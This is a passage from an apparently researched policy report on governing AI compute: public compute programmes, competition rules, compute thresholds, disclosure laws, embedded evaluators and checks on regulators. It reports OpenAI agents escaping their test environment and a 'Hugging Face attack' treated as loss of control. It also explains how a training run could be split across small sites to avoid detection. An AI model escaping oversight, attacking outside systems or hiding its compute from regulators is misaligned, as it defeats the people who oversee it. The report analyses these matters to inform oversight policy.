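The pilot mostly shares out machines that other organisations own. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six resources equalled about 5,000 H100s, measured at 16-bit speed. But 87.5% of this was one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October, and the rest equalled about 625 H100s. The cloud company Voltage Park later contributed one million H100-hours, according to NSF. That equals 114 H100s running for a year, and OpenAI's estimated fleet at the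 end of 2025 could do the same work in 34 minutes.

Researchers apply to the NAIRR Pilot with a proposal of up to three pages, which staff from the participating sites review. According to the pilot's instructions, the first call favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. CSET estimated that all the projects together received enough compute for 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3% of the 10²⁶ that triggered notification under Biden's 2023 order.

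The task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money pays for operations and coordination, not new machines. A separate NSF programme offers $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure.

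Europe owns more of its public compute. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, oversees 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also give start-ups and small companies free support. The most powerful European machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and cost about €500 million. EuroHPC allocates its share of the machines through open calls. In 2025 a company could use a fast procedure to request up to 50,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about six chips for a year. Larger requests went to expert reviewers.

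Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips similar to the H100. Researchers and small companies apply to use it through calls run by the government and UKRI, the national research funder. In 2023 the government promised £900 million for another supercomputer. The next government shelved the project in 2024, then revived it in 2025 with £750 million. Britain has also promised to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty Isambards would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

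| Programme | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's first resources, without Summit | 625 | 0.04% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Seven European gigafactories, if built | 1.4 million | 80% |

### The gigafactories

The European figure depends on sites that nobody has started to build. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). At those minimums, all seven would have 600,000 chips in total, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if they were all Nvidia B200s.

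EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that the sites should open within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.5-fold a year until mid-2028, the seven sites together would then have about 8% as much compute as OpenAI.

The EU hopes for €30 billion of investment, including up to €10 billion of public money. It would give up to €500 million to each smaller site and up to €1 billion to each larger one, and national governments would have to contribute at least as much. Only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, and the rest depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed. Eighteen countries had pledged about €3 billion by the end of July, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The firm money and the pledges together cover about 13% of the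 planned investment.

Private consortia would build and run the gigafactories. The EU and national governments would not own them, but would buy computing time in advance. These purchases would make it easier for the consortia to raise money, and give public bodies a say in how the hours they bought were used. The consortia would have much more freedom over the rest.

Investors may not come forward. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry doubts that enough companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Under the tender, the sites are expected to split their compute equally between training and inference, but industry experts put current demand closer to 30% training and 70% inference. They also complain that public funding covers only the chips, so the consortia must pay for buildings, networks, staff and electricity.

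The deadlines have moved too. Bids for all the sites were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In the same notice, EuroHPC left the deadline for the larger sites at 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December.

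### Do public buyers remain dependent?

A government that owns chips can decide who uses them, but it still depends on suppliers for more. A site with 100,000 chips that replaces them every five years needs 20,000 new ones a year. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get hardware. All three companies are American, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips will be too. The US government could therefore restrict supplies to the gigafactories, although taking away chips already installed there would be harder.

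In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to reject consortia in which cloud companies from outside Europe hold a dominant or controlling position. This rule would stop American hyperscalers from running sites built to reduce Europe's dependence on them, but it would not replace Nvidia's chips or CUDA software. The association's members compete with those hyperscalers, so they would gain from the rule.

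NAIRR depends even more on suppliers because many of its resources are donations. Nvidia offered about $30 million in resources, including 1,000 "node months" on its cloud, according to FedTech (2024). If each node has eight chips, the node months equal about 667 chips running for a year. But a later presentation by the NAIRR Pilot lists Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "On Pause". NSF counts more than 25 private partners, so the programme can survive if a few leave, but it cannot require them to keep donating.

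In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) warn more broadly that subsidies can strengthen dominant suppliers. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. One of their examples is TSMC, which planned a $40 billion investment in Arizona as the US government began subsidising chip factories. More public spending on compute could similarly increase Nvidia's sales.

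Even dependent public compute can give researchers some freedom. An international group of researchers used Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer, to train BLOOM, a language model they released publicly in 2022. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that open weights and public compute depend on each other, because outsiders cannot audit a large open model unless they have chips to run it on. Public programmes could therefore reserve computing time for testing open models, which takes far less compute than training a model to compete with the best.

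### Rules for the companies that already have compute

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that chips, cloud computing and AI models are prone to monopoly or domination by a few companies. They want governments to use the kinds of rules long applied to railways, telephone networks and other utilities, instead of relying on antitrust lawsuits after harm occurs. They also support public compute as an alternative for people who do not want to buy from the dominant companies. Vipra and Myers West propose several of the same rules.

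**Separation** would stop one company from running both a cloud business and an AI laboratory. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could deny wagons to competing mines. Similarly, a cloud company with its own models can give them priority when chips are scarce. Separation would prevent this, and Vipra and Myers West expect it to clarify who is responsible for a model's safety.

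Separating laboratories from data centres would also break up a chain of command. At Google, one chief executive can order both the laboratory and the data centres to stop a training run. After separation, two companies would have to cooperate. But outsiders might learn more, because if Google DeepMind and the other laboratories that use their parent companies' chips had to rent them from separate companies, those companies could report large training runs to a regulator. Legislators would have to write the rule carefully to get this benefit, since a rule about cloud businesses alone might miss Meta, which is not a major cloud provider.

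**Non-discrimination duties** would require companies to treat similar customers alike, without breaking the companies up. Suppose a cloud company has 60,000 spare chips. Its own laboratory wants all of them, and two outside developers want 30,000 each. At present the company can give everything to its laboratory. A rule that it fill the same fraction of every order would give the laboratory 30,000 chips and each outside developer 15,000. The company could no longer choose which rivals can grow, but customers would have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they needed.

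The duty could also prevent a provider from refusing a customer it considers reckless. Legislators could solve this by allowing refusals on published safety grounds, much as an airline that must accept all passengers can still refuse to carry explosives. Refused customers would need a quick way to appeal, or providers could use safety as an excuse to turn away competitors.

**Interoperability** means that software and data work with more than one supplier's products. Vipra and Myers West propose separating Nvidia's chips from its CUDA software, or requiring both to work with competing products. Either would weaken Nvidia's hold over programmers, and common cloud standards would weaken Amazon's and Microsoft's. But if developers could switch providers quickly, they could also leave one that asked difficult questions about safety. To prevent this, every provider would have to ask the same questions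 and share the answers with a regulator.

**Merger control** stops companies from gaining power through acquisitions. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. The FTC feared that Nvidia would restrict rivals' access to Arm's technology, which many chip companies rely on. Merger control may prevent some useful coordination, since reducing the number of developers usually lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It also has little effect on companies that grow by building data centres, as the hyperscalers mostly have.

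### Would more developers mean more racing?

If these measures worked, more companies could train advanced models. Each newcomer might cut corners to catch up, and regulators would have more companies to inspect. These problems hardly apply to NAIRR, whose users get too little compute to train such models. They are more serious for non-discrimination duties, which could help a well-funded newcomer get tens of thousands of chips.

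The usual reply is that rules can bind many companies at once. US regulators supervise more than 4,000 insured banks and watch the largest most closely. AI regulators could likewise focus on companies with enough compute to train a frontier model.

How well this works depends on the quality of the supervision. Suppose five unsupervised developers each have an independent 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 23%. If supervision prevented four accidents out of five, each developer's chance would fall to 1%, and the chance of at least one accident among twenty developers would be 18%, slightly lower than for the five unsupervised ones. With the same supervision, five developers would have only a 5% chance of at least one accident, so good supervision reduces the added risk from having more developers but doesn't remove it.

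The comparison with banking has limits. When a small bank fails, the government can repay its depositors, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied its weights. An AI regulator would therefore have to prevent accidents at small companies too, at least those with models that could cause a catastrophe.

### Training across scattered sites

Many developers are easier to oversee if each needs a large, visible data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some of the data, then combine their results after every small adjustment to the model. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers put the chips close together.

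In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Combining every 500 steps instead of every step means they communicate 500 times less often. The copies diverge between combinations, which can make training less efficient.

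Other developers have since used similar methods to train models over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations, or about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

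Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. That is a long time for such rapid growth to last, especially since the participants would eventually need as many chips between them as a frontier developer.

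Large companies also link their own data centres. Microsoft, for example, has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models across both. This makes it easier to find enough electricity but does not spread control, because one company still owns the sites. Each site is also big enough to see from space.

A developer that wanted to hide a training run would spread it across smaller sites. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 14,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The developer could divide them among 21 sites of about 700 chips each. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, each site would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, so satellites would be of little use for finding them. A rule that counted only the chips in one building would also miss the run.

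Regulators could still trace the chips through sales records, or require cloud companies to report customers who link several sites. The American export rule of November 2026 already counts linked data centres together when they share work. Spreading training across sites therefore weakens satellite surveillance and single-site limits much more than it weakens chip registries. It would weaken registries too if developers could rely on older, unregistered chips.

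### Pooling compute between middle powers

Countries that cannot match American spending on their own could buy compute together. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion. Nine countries sharing this equally would each pay about $8 billion, but they would have to spend much more to keep up in later years.

A European-led "CERN for AI" would be cheaper, at about €30–35 billion over its first three years, according to an estimate by the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. But governments have been more willing to endorse cooperation than to pay for it. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for cooperation on AI and computing infrastructure, but their declaration of intent does not oblige either country to fund a shared fleet.

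The gigafactory scheme has gone further, with eighteen countries signing a joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Yet the €3 billion they have pledged would pay for only about a twentieth of OpenAI's fleet, and much of it is for sites in their own countries. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each promised €100 million towards a smaller gigafactory. The Dutch government said in March that it had no room in its budget for the necessary commitments.

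Buying together gives small countries more bargaining power. A supplier is more likely to reserve chips for a single order of 600,000 than for seven competing orders, and members could agree in advance how to share the chips if fewer arrived than they ordered. But each country wants a data centre on its own territory, for jobs as well as security. A member without one would depend on its neighbours to keep its access open during a crisis.

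A less ambitious pool could run open-weight models instead of training its own. The best of these are only months behind the closed ones, and a few tens of thousands of chips could serve many hospitals, universities and public offices. No American company could cut the pool's members off from a model they had already downloaded. However, the members would rely on other developers, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing new models.

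## How can those who control compute be held to account?

Even if governments build public compute and enforce competition law, a few companies will probably control most AI compute for years. Europe and several American states have passed laws that hold these companies accountable for some of their decisions. In late 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies agreed to.

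### Which training runs count?

A frontier AI law has to specify which developers it covers, and legislators usually do this with a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶. Anyone who knows enough about the hardware can estimate the total:

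operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of it:

20,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵

This run would pass the European threshold after about a week, but it would have to continue for 72 days to reach California's.

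A cloud provider that knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to guess the number format and the utilisation. An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which many developers use for training, as with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation might be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The same 30 days could therefore mean between 1.0 and 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider could still tell which side of each threshold this run is on, but it could not do so from the bill for a run much closer to either threshold.

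An inspector can check the estimate against the model's size and training data, using the rule of six operations per weight per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also above Europe's threshold and below California's. If the two methods gave very different answers, the inspector would have a reason to ask about missing chips or data.

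### What do thresholds miss?

A compute threshold identifies large training runs, which are not always the dangerous ones. It doesn't measure how many copies of a model the developer later runs or what those copies can access. Both mattered when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July.

A regulator that watches only training compute can also miss faster progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and suspected that AI was helping to improve AI.

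Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a run that matches the frontier today will be a tenth of the frontier's size in 17 months, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. The European Commission can amend its threshold or designate a model that falls below it. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

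SB 53 also has a financial threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no product would be exempt from them. Compute is still a useful first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

### What must developers explain, and to whom?

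| Law | What the developer must explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, efforts to reduce systemic risks, serious incidents, security | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risks of new models, risks from internal use, serious incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
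| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, which could expose a developer that publishes a good safety framework but doesn't follow it.

The European law has the strongest consequences. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model's source code and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. But it can keep a model off only the European market. It has no power over a training run in Texas, and a developer that kept its best model for internal use in America might never have to show it to the Commission.

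The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not define "appropriate" and that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The emergency office that receives the report can't order the developer to stop anything. California's November plan would fill that gap.

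The state can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If each incident counted as one violation of SB 53 and drew the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $80 million. That is about 0.5% of its reported cloud bill for 2025, so the penalty alone would be a weak deterrent. Other laws may allow larger penalties or let a court order the company to change how it works.

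### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model itself. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research does this kind of work and would benefit if companies agreed to embedded evaluators, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

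The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how little outsiders can learn from a short visit. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They wrote in their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that those agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

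Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, then argued with the evaluators about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

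The two programmes that followed differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI pre-approves the staff |
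| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a conclusion |
| Power to stop a training run | None announced | None announced |

### METR at Anthropic

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic withholds customer data and privileged legal communications. It also withholds details of model architecture because it fears leaks to the other companies that METR evaluates. It says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can complain publicly about redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

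Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

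METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress shows how much redaction can remove. The work was separate from the embedding programme, which began later. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up. METR's report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to ETV Bharat. As a result, METR said, the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal.

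Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for speeding up too. The second reason is serious, since a report meant to reduce a danger shouldn't spread it. But Anthropic also decides which details that reason covers, and it was about to sell shares to the public when it decided.

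### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

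Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but critics say OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that there were no standards for such work yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

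Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but an employee with a serious concern may still hesitate to speak when the company knows who is talking.

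Recent events make that hesitation more likely. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to deal with it. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, but legislators could extend it to cover reports to evaluators that the state has approved.

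### Who can stop a run, and who pays?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only warn managers and publish its findings. If a half-finished model started breaking out of its test environment, METR's staff might hear about it within hours, but somebody else would have to stop the run. A law could at least require evaluators to report such incidents to the state immediately.

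Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. In August, it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But METR uses the companies' models for free and could not do its job if they withdrew access.

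Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that who appoints and pays an auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

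AI regulators could copy this by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the evaluators themselves. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few groups are qualified to evaluate models, and a model's safety is harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. An honest, independent evaluator can therefore pass a model that is unsafe.

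### Public participation

Evaluators can estimate a risk, but they have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. A citizens' assembly is one way to ask the public. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members are briefed by experts and discuss the question before making recommendations.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, classify such exercises by how much power an organisation gives up:

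| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Advises, on a question the organisation chose |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and is binding |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen |

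Accountability increases most from L1 to L2. At L1 a company can ignore the advice without comment, but at L2 it can reject a decision only publicly and through a known procedure. L3 removes this veto, though the decision must still be legal and technically possible.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI is a real example. In 2023 the company asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. It removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Only one principle, about respecting people with disabilities, reached a model that customers could use, when Anthropic added it to the principles for Claude 3 in 2024. The exercise fits L1, because Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The participants influenced how a chatbot behaves but had no say over whether Anthropic should train a larger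 one.

Governments also find it hard to let an assembly decide. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention without filtering them. But in 2020 he immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and his government later weakened or dropped many others.

An assembly would be too slow to stop a training run, but it could help decide the rules in advance. For example, a law could require a new assembly whenever a developer planned a run ten times larger than any before it, and make the assembly's choice of safety conditions binding for two years. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a badly informed or unrepresentative process can commit an organisation to a bad decision, so a developer or government should improve the process before giving it more power.

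Organisers also have to decide which public to ask. A 100-member assembly drawn by lottery from the world's population would include about four Americans. Anthropic's exercise included only Americans, although people everywhere use its models and could be harmed by an accident.

### Who checks the regulator?

A regulator that can inspect every developer and halt any training run would itself hold a lot of unaccountable power unless the law limited it. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes several centres of authority that check one another, based on the separation of powers and federalism. Four more specific limits would help.

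**Limits on data collection** reduce the damage from leaks and misuse. To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation, but not the training data or the names of a cloud provider's small customers. It could examine sensitive code on the developer's premises without copying it, and delete old records. Attackers target even careful organisations. In 2026 thieves stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and attackers later probed its systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

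Judicial review lets a developer challenge an order before judges who don't work for the regulator. Under the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. American export controls mostly lack judicial review. People outside the company need to be able to go to court too, because a developer has no reason to appeal against a regulator that is too lenient with it.

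**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider powers they granted in a hurry. The US Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, renewed them repeatedly, and let three lapse in 2020. An AI law could put expiry dates on its compute threshold and emergency powers. But a divided legislature might let a useful power lapse by accident, or companies might concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

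**Divided authority** gives different bodies the power to investigate, issue orders and judge. Its effect depends on whether each body can act alone. Suppose companies have a 20% chance of capturing any given regulator. If either of two independent regulators can open an investigation, companies must capture both to prevent it, which has a 4% chance. If both must approve an order to stop a run, companies can block it by capturing either one, which has a 36% chance. It would therefore make sense to let any of several bodies investigate or order a short pause, but require wider agreement for a long one.

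### Capture and the cost of secrecy

AI developers can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Its staff may learn most of what they know from developers, hope to work for them later, or avoid conflict so that they keep getting information. Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. METR and Redwood told Reuters that how they wrote and redacted their report on OpenAI was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A regulator would have less reason to worry about this if developers were required by law to let it in.

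Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. If a regulator lets a dangerous run continue, outsiders need to know what the regulator knew at the time. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. This protects trade secrets and may make developers more candid, but it also prevents the public from comparing companies or noticing when one has several similar accidents.

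The method behind this year's speedup may be dangerous to publish now but common knowledge in 18 months. A law could therefore require developers to give evaluators' full reports to the regulator and a legislative committee immediately, publish the conclusions within weeks, and release the redacted evidence after a fixed period unless a judge extends that period. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have kept its methods from competitors in November, but it would no longer have decided how long to keep them secret.
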